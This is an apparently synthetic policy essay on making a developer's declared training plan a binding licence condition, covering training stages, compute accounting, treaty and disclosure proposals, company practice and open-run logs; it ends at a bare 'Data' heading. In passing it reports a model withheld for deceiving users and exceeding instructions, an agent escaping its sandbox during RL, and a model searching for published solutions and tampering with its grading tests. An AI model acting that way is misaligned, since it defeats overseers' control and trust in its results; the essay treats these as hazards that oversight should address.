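# Declared training plans as binding licence conditions, and the rules for changing them

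## What a declared training plan is and why an approval would depend on it

A declared training plan is a developer's written description of how it intends to train an AI model, given to a regulator before training begins. The plan states the amount of computation, the training data, the model's architecture (its internal layout and size) and the training methods. Under a licensing system for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, the regulator would read the plan alongside the developer's argument that the training run is safe enough, and use both to decide whether to approve the run. No such system appears to exist yet.

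Training a frontier model takes weeks or months, and engineers learn things during the run that they could not have known when the plan was approved. If the plan is only background information, a developer can win approval for one run and carry out another. But if every line of it is binding, engineers need a regulator's permission to fix a fault, even in the middle of the night. A workable rule has to fall between these extremes, and writing one takes some knowledge of what happens during a run.

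### The stages of a training run

A large language model consists mostly of hundreds of billions, sometimes trillions, of numbers called parameters, or weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training means adjusting those numbers.

Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage. The developer splits an enormous body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The data mixture, meaning the shares of the training data that come from web pages, books, code, scientific papers and other sources, strongly affects what the model becomes good at. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

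Developers commonly change the data mixture towards the end of pretraining. In these later stages, which many call mid-training, they train the model on a smaller quantity of selected material, such as mathematics, code or very long documents. A plan that listed a single mixture for the whole of such a run would be inaccurate from the day the developer filed it.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program or working through a proof, and a grader (software, another model or a person) scores the attempts. Training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. Safety training uses some of the same methods for a different purpose. Developers show the model examples of the conduct they want, such as declining to help with a weapon, and reward it for behaving that way. They often mix this work into the RL stage instead of saving it for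 the end.

Several RL runs can also start from the same base model. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, relayed a Wall Street Journal report on GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release because it deceived users and exceeded its instructions in tests. OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through further RL and build later models from it. A regulator would have to decide whether the further RL counts as part of the old run or as a new one, because that determines whether an existing approval covers it.

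The hazards also differ by stage. A model only predicts text during pretraining, but during RL it writes and runs code, calls tools and works inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. It may find a way out of the sandbox, and that can cause harm before there is a finished model to test. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes one such escape at OpenAI, in which an agent gained access to a public chatbot service during a training task.

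### Measuring a run in FLOP

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one addition or multiplication of the kind AI chips perform. FLOP per second is a different unit that measures a chip's speed.

For pretraining, a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N includes only those in use.

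Training a hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25, FLOP. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second at its peak. At 40 per cent of that speed, 20,000 chips would finish the run in about 35 days. Anyone who knows the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run can therefore roughly check the compute a developer declares.

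The compute needed for RL is harder to estimate in advance because nobody knows precisely how many attempts each task will take. The model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, and a developer may generate many attempts for each useful one.

### What a licence condition is

A licence condition is a term of an approval that the holder must follow and an authority can enforce. For example, some people hold a driving licence on condition that they wear glasses. A driver who doesn't wear them breaks the condition even if he drives perfectly, and the police can act before there is a crash. The condition ensures that he can see well enough to drive, which the authority assumed when it granted the licence.

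If a training plan were a binding licence condition, a regulator could act when a licensee (the developer that holds the approval) departed from it, without first proving that the departure made the model dangerous. Such proof would be very hard to get during a training run. A public promise by the company doesn't give the regulator this power. The company can withdraw the promise, or break it and suffer some damage to its reputation.

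### Why the safety argument depends on the plan

In aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries, engineers give the regulator a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The setting is part of the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". According to *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026), safety engineers define that context by drawing a boundary around the system, with the parts the designer controls inside it, and then specifying the environmental conditions under which they claim the system is safe. They do not try to show that it would be safe in a contrived situation it was not designed for.

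Arguments that an AI system is safe usually concern deployment, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should also be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop, and it defines development to include training and fine-tuning. Before training, though, there is no system to examine. The developer has results from earlier and smaller models, forecasts from scaling laws (fitted curves that relate compute and data to performance), and facts about the proposed run, such as what it will filter out of the data and how it will contain the model. From this evidence it can conclude only that the risk will be acceptable if it trains the model in a certain way, under certain safeguards. The declared training plan sets out those conditions.

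Suppose the developer of the invented run argues as follows. Its previous model used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and scored far below the danger threshold on tests of biological-weapons knowledge. The new run doubles the compute, and past experience suggests this will close only part of the gap. Engineers will remove papers on enhancing pathogens from the training data. The RL tasks will all be mathematics and coding, in a sandbox with no internet connection. The regulator finds this persuasive and approves the run.

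Halfway through training, results look good and the developer doubles the number of tokens. The run will now use 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, four times as much as its predecessor, and the forecast no longer covers it. Later the RL team adds tasks that require browsing the web, so the argument can no longer rely on the lack of an internet connection. If the engineers had instead replaced some faulty chips with identical ones, every premise would still have been true.

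The altered run may still be safe, but the regulator has lost its reason for believing so, and somebody has to supply a new one. This is the main argument for making a plan binding and for sending certain changes back to the regulator. It also suggests that the binding parts of a plan should be those that the safety argument uses as premises.

For risks that arise only on release, a regulator has some reason to ignore the plan and test the finished model, since testing the model itself is more reliable than a forecast. But those tests would come too late if an agent escaped its sandbox during RL or a thief copied the weights before testing began.

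A more awkward objection is that following the plan guarantees very little, since training can produce surprises even when every input matches the declaration. Long doubts that anyone yet knows how to apply safety engineering to highly capable AI, because doing so raises unsolved scientific questions. If the original safety argument was bad, a binding plan can hold the developer to an unsafe run. Binding keeps the run consistent with the argument, but the regulator still has to judge whether the argument is sound.

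### Two proposals that come close

The strictest version of prior approval is in a treaty draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that regards advanced AI as a likely cause of human extinction. The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would sort training runs by size.

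| Training compute | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Coalition authorities approve and monitor the run |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

The ceiling is deliberately low because nobody knows at what scale dangerous abilities appear. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so training either would have been illegal. The invented run above is 24 times the ceiling.

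The coalition would enforce the rules through the chips, an approach that Yonadav Shavit had earlier developed into a detailed monitoring design. It would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. A rough calculation supports that limit. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a hidden cluster of 16 H100s could enter the monitored band without permission, reaching 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days, but it would need almost five years to reach the ceiling of 10^24.

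An agreement of this kind would supply the outside authority that a binding plan needs, with power to approve a run beforehand and monitor it afterwards. It would also limit total compute more firmly than any licence, since no developer could get an exemption by arguing that its run was safe. But a compute threshold treats two runs of 5 × 10^23 FLOP the same, even if one model is trained on children's stories and the other on virology. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms and data make models of a given size more capable every year, and they would restrict AI research for that reason. To tell good runs from bad ones within the monitored band, the authorities would need to know about data and methods, and a declared plan is the natural place to record them.

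Scher and colleagues reject licensing for frontier models altogether. They argue that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. If they are right, a regulator has no sound basis for approving a frontier safety case, however tightly the training plan binds the developer. They also concede that the political will for the agreement they propose does not exist.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, asks for much less. Sixteen companies had promised at the AI Seoul Summit of 2024 to assess the risks of their models before and during training, and to be open about how they did it. Belfield's paper, from January 2025, works out what they might disclose before a run starts:

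- the expected start and end dates
- the expected compute in FLOP
- a description of the pretraining data, for example how much biological sequence data it contains
- the capability level the company expects, and whether that comes near a risk threshold
- how the company will monitor capabilities and risks during training
- the location, ownership, power source and size of the computing cluster
- physical, personnel and cyber security
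- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long

The items can be checked against one another because scaling laws relate duration, compute, amount of data and expected capability. A company that declares a huge budget but a modest model would need to explain the mismatch. Belfield also wants a later comparison of what the company announced with what it did, which would be a rudimentary compliance check.

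Companies may object to the burden or to the loss of commercial secrets. Belfield answers that they already have all this information, that writing it up costs little compared with the run, and that they can give the sensitive parts to their home government alone. The answer on burden is convincing if the company files only once, before the run starts, but would be less so if it had to refile whenever an expectation changed.

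Disclosure of this kind would give governments the baseline they need to identify departures, but it would not oblige companies to stay near that baseline. The figures are expectations and the scheme is voluntary, so a company that doubled its compute midway through training would break no rule. Belfield's list also omits architecture and RL methods. Belfield acknowledges that surprises happen during training, and treats them as a reason for companies to monitor their runs and tell others how they do it.

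### Company practice at the end of 2026

By the start of December 2026, OpenAI had written a good deal about safety reviews of training, but only as company practice or proposals. None of it gave an outside body the power to enforce a training plan.

The document closest to this subject is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September 2026. It followed a summer of security incidents during which the company paused its largest planned RL run, among other steps, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). In it, OpenAI said that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it could not yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

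According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an account on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a colleague who did not help draft the safety case writes a dissent looking for flaws in it, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a new security vulnerability, could invalidate the safety case, OpenAI is to have a plan ready for pausing every affected run. The company thus accepts the reasoning above that a safety argument can lapse during training, and that the run should not simply continue when it does.

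However, the people who decide that an approval has lapsed all work for OpenAI, and OpenAI expects to keep revising the guidelines. The guidelines also cover only part of the process. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they apply to RL training and leave out deployment. They also set no such requirement for pretraining, where a developer makes its largest decisions about data and architecture. Mowshowitz thought that adopting the guidelines in full would leave the industry far better off, but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

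OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, describes safety reviews when a model moves from research to internal use, and again when it moves from internal use to public release. These reviews do not fall between pretraining and mid-training or between one RL run and the next, so a developer could change its training plan several times without reaching one. The risk processes in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy Californian and European law, apply later still, to models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally.

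On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, quotes the company as offering them model checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), source code and training data, as each evaluation requires. Apollo is to place six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, from which OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential material. An inspector checking a run against its plan would want much the same access, but the assessors have it by agreement with the company they are assessing. Mowshowitz judged that it fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

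In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, to be shared by the whole industry and not just applied to OpenAI's own runs. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would test whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

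OpenAI suggests using perplexity, together with other evaluations, to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A score of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. A perplexity threshold applies to the results of training, while a training plan fixes the inputs. A developer can decide how many FLOP to use but can only forecast the resulting perplexity, so such a threshold would catch a surprise that a plan had missed. Citing the technology site TechCrunch, InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, grants that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. It also reports that outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published because they come from the company's internal code. InfoCom adds that the proposal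 doesn't specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what part governments would play.

Elsewhere OpenAI has promised to build voluntary standards with other laboratories "with or without government support". Mowshowitz mentioned in a single sentence of his September newsletter that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to found a standards body by early 2027, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The plan should be treated as unconfirmed, and he did not say whether the body would deal with training. An association of developers could write a good template for training plans, but only a government can give it the powers it would need to make a plan a licence condition.

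*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, from the newsletter thezvi, reproduces a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that a draft federal bill from Anthropic would set an enormously high bar for the executive branch to block the development or deployment of a model. Even with a lower bar, a power to block differs from a binding plan. It lets a government stop a training run that it already has grounds to fear, whereas a licence condition would require the developer to explain a change to the run before making it.

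## How far real training runs depart from their plans

A binding plan would be a small burden if engineers seldom changed a run after starting it. The best evidence of how runs change comes from a few open projects that publish their logs, including their mistakes. These projects replaced data, moved to different chips, altered an architecture and, in one case, abandoned the run and started over. A much larger company run in 2026 had almost no changes during pretraining, but its RL stage was far less orderly.

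### Pretraining in the open

Marin, an open project based at Stanford University, trained an 8-billion-parameter model without settling the whole recipe beforehand. The team started with the data and chips it had and expected to improve on them as it went. It later divided the run into five phases, none of which it had planned.

About 93 per cent of the initial data came from DCLM, a public collection of web text. After 2.7 trillion tokens, the team gained access to a different machine. To make good use of it, they tripled the batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each update to its weights) and raised the learning rate (which controls the size of each update) by 70 per cent. They also realised they had been using an older model's settings for encoding the order of tokens, and corrected them.

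By about 3.7 trillion tokens they were running low on DCLM, so they began a cooldown, a closing phase in which the learning rate falls and developers usually add their best data. This produced a respectable model at 4.78 trillion tokens, and the run could have ended there. But they had time to train further, so they raised the learning rate again, switched to Nemotron-CC, another web collection, and continued to 12.75 trillion tokens. Total compute, by the 6 × N × D rule, grew from about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP to 6.1 × 10^23. A declaration that matched the run at 4.78 trillion tokens would have covered little more than a third of the final compute.

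The team had always intended to add data, but some of the datasets were still being prepared when training began, so even an honest applicant could not have described them properly. Reconstructing the changes afterwards can also be difficult. Marin gives the batch-size increase as 50 per cent in one place and threefold in another, and readers can tell which is right only from the batch sizes it lists. In Marin's *Tootsie 8B phoenix cooldown ("starling")*, a log of the last phase, an engineer admits making a mistake in part of the run and restarting from a slightly earlier checkpoint.

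Marin had a firmer plan for its next model, which had 32 billion parameters. It would scale up the smaller model's architecture and reuse the data mixture and settings that had worked. The first problem was the hardware. The team was using four groups of TPUs, Google's AI chips, that Google could take back at short notice. When only three groups were available, the engineers cut the batch from 8,192 sequences to 7,680 so that it would divide by three. They restored the original size when they moved to an older, reserved machine. According to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the older chips needed only a slight software change.

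A more serious problem was that the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error that should fall steadily during training, kept jumping and then recovering. Marin's team recalls in its log that some outsiders who saw the public charts thought the run was doomed, while others thought it was probably fine. At step 56,400 the engineers tightened the limit on large adjustments to the weights. They added a second filter at about step 72,200, then accidentally switched it off for a few thousand steps. By step 80,000 they could no longer control the jumps in the loss.

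The developers tried rebuilding the internal state of the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), then switching to a different optimiser, but neither worked for long. Finally, they kept the trained weights and changed the architecture by adding QK-norm, which rescales the numbers a model compares to determine which earlier tokens matter to the current one. The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens and the spikes disappeared. They made the architecture change 42 per cent of the way through a run that eventually took 192,000 steps.

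The Marin team had considered QK-norm at the outset but left it out because its 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial run had both been stable without it. The plan was wrong even though the team had tested models both smaller and larger than the one it planned to train.

The team made another change near the end of training, when it had almost finished the cooldown and found two faults. Questions from GSM8K, a standard test of school mathematics, had got into the training data, and a weak shuffling method gave the model long stretches of similar text. The engineers went back to step 160,000 and repeated the cooldown with a better shuffle and different mathematics data, adding educational Python code partway through. The score on GSM8K rose from 54.7 to 69.1, and the score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 29.3 to 42.7. The abandoned cooldown had used 1.07 trillion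 tokens, a sixth as many as went into the finished model.

*The Smol Training Playbook*, from Hugging Face, a company that develops and hosts open AI models, describes a run the company's engineers restarted from scratch. They planned to train SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 11 trillion tokens using 384 chips. Training slowed sharply at launch because the data had outgrown its storage. The engineers moved the data, replaced the software that fed it to the model, and then reshuffled the data because the new software was reading long documents straight through.

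After a relaunch the loss curve looked fine, but at about 1 trillion tokens the model was scoring lower than its smaller, 1.7-billion-parameter predecessor had at the same stage. The engineers had split the new model across pairs of chips, and a bug had given both halves the same random starting numbers. They found the bug within a day and fixed it with a small code change. The fix could not correct the starting numbers of a model already in training, so they discarded about 9 per cent of the planned training and began again. For the rest of the month, the only problems were hardware failures.

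### A large run that went to plan

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) is strong evidence that a developer can declare a pretraining run accurately, even though the runs above departed from their plans. The model has a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them on each token. Microsoft AI pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens, or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the compute used to train Marin's 32-billion-parameter model. The loss spiked several times early on and recovered by itself. The engineers skipped no data and made no manual changes to the configuration.

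Microsoft AI had prepared extensively for the run. The architecture was the fifth major generation of the design, and the company had already trained a smaller model on the same number of tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, that earlier run used about two-thirds as much compute as the final one. The team also tested proposed changes on a series of increasingly large models, because an improvement that helps a small model may not help a large one.

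One experiment shows why a safety case should be cautious about small-scale tests. Microsoft AI trained two 23-billion-parameter models for about 20 trillion tokens each, changing only the data mixture. Small-scale tests had predicted that a science-heavy mixture would do better than a code-heavy one at predicting scientific text. The science-heavy model did do better at first, but the code-heavy model overtook it midway through training. The engineers suspected that the cause was two repetitive sources, which made up 11.8 per cent of the science mixture and 0.3 per cent of the code mixture. If they had committed to the science mixture for a real run, they would have had good reason to ask for a change.

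### Four kinds of change

The changes in these runs fall into four kinds according to what the engineers were trying to do.

| Kind | Purpose | Example | Likely effect on capability or safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Make a faulty run work as intended | Hugging Face restarts after the random-number bug | Mostly restores the expected result |
| Optimisation | Train faster or more steadily | Marin triples the batch size on a new machine | Usually small |
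| Redirection | Change what the model learns, or for how long | Hugging Face adds new mathematics and code data to SmolLM2 | Often large |
| Addition after the planned end | Continue from a finished model | Marin resumes its 8-billion-parameter run after the first cooldown | Often large, and later than any tests of the finished model |

The last column is a judgement, and repairs are the hardest changes to classify. Fixing SmolLM3 made it much better than the faulty version, but only as good as the engineers had originally expected. A safety case based on that expectation would still hold after the fix. If the developer had instead based the safety case on tests of the faulty model at 1 trillion tokens, fixing the bug would have invalidated it.

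A developer can also combine a repair with a redirection. When Marin repeated its cooldown, it removed the leaked test questions, which was a repair, and added Python code, which was a redirection. The published scores don't show the effect of each change separately. A licensee could honestly call the whole rerun a repair and still give the regulator a model whose programming score is 13 points higher.

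A regulator also can't tell much about how dangerous a change is from which part of the plan it alters. Adding QK-norm changed the architecture, but the model stayed the same size and could continue learning from the same data. New data can have a far larger effect. When SmolLM2 was lagging in mathematics and programming, Hugging Face built new datasets for both and introduced them mid-training. If the subject had been biology, the same routine decision could have supplied the knowledge that the developer of the invented run had promised to filter out. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face scheduled the better mathematics and code data from the start, so a change made during one run became part of the plan for the next.

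Optimisation settings rarely matter much to safety, but the learning-rate schedule can indicate how committed a developer is to its declared training length. A cosine schedule lowers the learning rate along a curve that must end at a chosen step, so extending the run properly means starting again. Many developers now hold the learning rate steady and lower it only near the end, which lets them continue for as long as they like. Microsoft AI used a cosine schedule for pretraining. Marin and Hugging Face used the more flexible schedule, which proved useful in Marin's 8-billion-parameter run.

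Even small additions after the planned end can improve a model's performance. Marin ran some short side experiments starting from the first cooldown of that model. In one, which added synthetic mathematics problems, the GSM8K score rose from 50.9 to 61.1. A limit on total compute would probably miss an addition of this size, and so would a regulator who tested the model at the cooldown and made no further checks.

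### Why reinforcement learning is hard to declare

In pretraining, most of the data exists beforehand, and the developer can train on a chosen number of tokens and then stop. In RL, much of the data comes from the model's own attempts, so the data depends on how capable the model already is.

Microsoft AI's method chooses tasks according to how well the model performs on them during training. The model attempts each problem 16 times. If between 5 and 80 per cent of the attempts succeed, the system generates a full group of 128 attempts, and it trains on the problem only if the success rate for the whole group is between 10 and 80 per cent. Problems that the model nearly always or nearly never solves would teach it little. A problem that is too hard in the first week may therefore enter training in the third. Before training, Microsoft AI could have declared the selection rule and its pool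 of more than 5 million science, mathematics and programming problems, but not the mixture that the model would learn from.

The course of the run was equally hard to foresee. Microsoft AI trained three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for software engineering and other work with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then trained a single model on their outputs and finished with a short RL stage. The science run was the longest and collapsed several times. Small numerical differences between the software that generated attempts and the software that trained the model on them could build up until performance suddenly fell.

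Restarting from a checkpoint saved before a collapse often failed, because the fault had entered the weights many steps earlier. The engineers instead collected about a million of the model's successful solutions, trained a fresh copy of the base model on them, and resumed RL from there. They used the same technique to move the run onto newer base models.

That technique would complicate licensing. An approval that names a particular base model no longer fits once the developer swaps in another, even though the abilities gained through RL carry over. The compute spent on the abandoned model also contributed to the new one, but a calculation based on the new model's size and training tokens would omit it.

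Other settings changed during training. The engineers first let the model write up to 8,000 tokens per attempt, then repeatedly doubled the limit until it reached 128,000. They lowered the learning rate by a tenth for the longer attempts and, at the last step, dropped the penalty for long answers. The learning-rate cut was ordinary optimisation, but the longer limit affected capability because it gave the model room to reason through harder problems.

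The task environments changed because the model cheated. Its software tasks came from real repairs to public code, and Microsoft AI found the model searching the internet and the project's stored history for the published solution, and tampering with the tests that graded it. The engineers restricted network access, erased the later history and hid the tests, and they kept strengthening the defences against tampering as they monitored the model. Nobody could have listed all these fixes in advance, and if a rule made engineers wait for permission to apply them, the model would keep practising these cheats in the meantime.

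Network access can also widen. Microsoft AI cut its sandboxes off from the network by default but allowed some tasks to reach approved sites, for example to install software. In the invented run, one such exception would matter more than repeated collapses and restarts, because the safety case assumed no internet connection.

How a developer combines its graders' scores deserves the same attention. For part of its training, Microsoft AI used a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answers people will prefer. An audit found that the reward model gave at least 3 out of 5 to 87.8 per cent of the answers that broke safety policy. Microsoft AI therefore gives the lowest possible reward to any answer that fails the safety check, however good it is otherwise. A plan that said only "safety is part of the reward" would also be true if the company averaged the scores, but the resulting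 model could behave quite differently. Microsoft AI also uses AI judges, which it values partly because it can adjust them without collecting new human ratings. Such changes are therefore quick to make and easy for an outsider to miss.

Some of these disruptions should become less common. MAI-Thinking-1 was the company's first in-house reasoning model, and its training collapsed less often as the software improved. But even with better software, a developer can't know in advance which tasks will help a model learn or how it will try to cheat. A run may also stop for reasons unrelated to learning, as OpenAI's did during the security incidents of summer 2026.

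### The missing frontier logs

All this evidence comes from developers that chose to publish. The open runs are also small. SmolLM3 took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP and Marin's 32-billion-parameter model took about 1.2 × 10^24, which is a twentieth of the invented run's compute. Even Microsoft AI's pretraining used about a quarter of the invented run's compute.

Large companies probably change their plans less during pretraining than the open projects did. Marin worked with whatever chips it could get and treated improvisation as part of the method. A company with reserved chips and a rehearsed recipe has less need to improvise. But outsiders can trace an open project's decisions, including those that went wrong. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* links experiments to the discussion behind them, the training data logs and the conclusion.

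Company reports are weaker evidence about failures. Hugging Face contrasts its own troubles with "all those polished technical reports". Microsoft AI is unusually open about its RL collapses. It also says that nobody intervened in pretraining, but this is the company's own account, and it concerns the run that became the finished model. A company could truthfully say the same after abandoning a bad run and publishing only the one that replaced it.

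Declaring something before the run starts would help with this. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that Marin published a predicted loss of 2.252 before training a new model and then achieved a lower one. The account is a brief repost on an aggregator, so it needs confirming. Marin would count a lower loss than predicted as a success, but a regulator might worry that the model was more capable than the safety case had assumed. The prediction also covers only the result, so engineers could meet it after changing almost everything else.

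The most useful evidence for a licensing decision would be the change log from the applicant's previous training run. It would show which settings the engineers changed, how far into training they changed them, and how many of those changes could have waited a day for the regulator's answer.

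## Turning the plan into enforceable conditions

An inspector can enforce a condition only if the inspector and the licensee would measure the same thing in the same way. "The run will use about 7 × 10^25 FLOP" fails that test because it leaves open whether abandoned work counts and how much variation "about" allows. Conditions on compute, data, architecture and methods all need more precise wording. The illustrative plan below is for a larger model than the one in the earlier invented run.

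| Item | Declared value |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 300 billion active parameters (those the model uses on each token), 30 trillion tokens, 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Total compute | 7.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Data | 60% web pages, 20% code, 10% maths and science, 10% other |
| Biological sequences | 0.1% of all tokens, counted within the maths and science share |
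| RL tasks | Mathematics, science questions and software repair |
| Rewards | Automatic tests and one reward model |
| Access | Sandboxed code tools, no internet |
| Commitment | Graders never see the model's reasoning |

### Compute

The pretraining figure comes from the rule of thumb 6 × N × D, which gives 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The rule leaves out some of the computation that relates distant words to one another, which grows with the length of the text, but the error is usually small. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's research centre, compares the rule with a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The rule gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 per cent. A developer training mainly on very long documents would need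 the detailed calculation.

RL compute includes both generating the attempts and training on them. For this model, generating a token takes 2 × N, or 6 × 10^11, operations, and training on one takes 6 × N, or 1.8 × 10^12. Suppose the model generates 15 trillion tokens and the developer trains it on 3.9 trillion of them. Generation takes 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and training takes 7.0 × 10^24, which together use up the RL budget. A developer that counted only the training would report less than half the true figure.

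The gap was far wider for AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, searching through possible continuations before each move. Erben and colleagues estimate that generating a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and learning from it took 10^11, so generation used well over 99 per cent of the compute.

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) already sets official rules for counting training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP normally have extra duties. The Commission asks developers to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data (text written by a model) and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate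 all 100. Erben and colleagues would exclude more compute than the Commission does.

| Compute spent on | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| RL attempts | Counts them as private synthetic data, including rejected ones | Count attempts that the model learns from |
| Other synthetic data that the developer keeps private | Counts it, including rejected samples | Recommend leaving it out if other models could reuse it |
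| Failed experiments | Leaves them out | Leave them out |
| Merging models by averaging their weights | Counts the training behind the combined weights | Count a shared base once, then add each model's own training |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Leaves it out | Leave it out |
| Training a separate reward model | Leaves it out | Leave it out in most cases |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Leaves them out | Leave them out |

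These choices greatly change the totals. Erben and colleagues' annex lets developers omit outputs that are never used to update the weights. On a strict reading, that would reduce the RL stage above from 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to about 9.4 × 10^24. They also consider a large model assembled from ten smaller ones, each trained with 10^25 FLOP. By default, they would count only the largest model's 10^25 FLOP, whereas the Commission's rule appears to give 10^26. They admit that a developer could hide compute this way, and suggest that regulators revisit the default if anyone does.

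Leaving failed experiments out of a compute count makes sense when the purpose is to estimate how capable a finished model is. A licence also has to cover what happens during training, because a model could escape its sandbox in a run that the developer later abandons. A licensee should therefore keep two tallies, one of the compute behind the final model and one of all the compute it used under the licence, including restarts and discarded branches.

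Distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", needs its own rule. Neither method counts the teacher's training, so a developer could stay within its limit while the student learned from a far larger model. The licence should require the developer to name every model whose outputs enter training and state how much compute each one took to train. This rule would also cover RL gains carried over to a fresh base model, as Microsoft AI's were.

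The European Commission asks for compute estimates accurate to within 30 per cent, partly because developers often have to make them before training ends. That margin may be tolerable if the estimate is used only to decide whether a model is above 10^25 FLOP. On the illustrative plan, though, 30 per cent is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the whole RL budget, so a licensee could repeat its entire RL stage and stay within the margin.

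Compute can be estimated from parameters and tokens or from chips and running time, and the choice between these methods is another source of error. Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models. They recommend reporting both and averaging them, but their main text specifies the geometric mean and their annex the harmonic mean. For estimates of 7.0 × 10^25 and 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean is 8.3 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 8.2 × 10^25. The gap is small, but a licence has to specify one formula. The developer should also use the same method for its declaration and its final count, so that any bias affects both figures equally. The other method can then be used as a check.

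Erben and colleagues would also excuse developers from tracking smaller operations in detail if these add up to less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the authority asks. They are thinking of thresholds spaced by factors of ten. Here 20 per cent is 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or seven-eighths of the RL budget, so a licence would need a much smaller exemption. A workable condition might read:

> The licensee shall use no more than 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, plus any tolerance stated in this licence. It shall count every operation that trains the model or generates material for training it, including material the licensee discards. It shall not move unused compute from one stage to the other.

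A limit like this controls the scale of the run, which most capability forecasts are based on, but it does little to control changes late in training that use little compute. The Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 405B went through preference tuning, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers. Erben and colleagues estimate that this stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly one part in 80,000 of the model's training compute. The average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. No compute limit would catch a change that uses so little compute, so the licence also needs conditions on data and methods, and tests of the model itself.

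### Data

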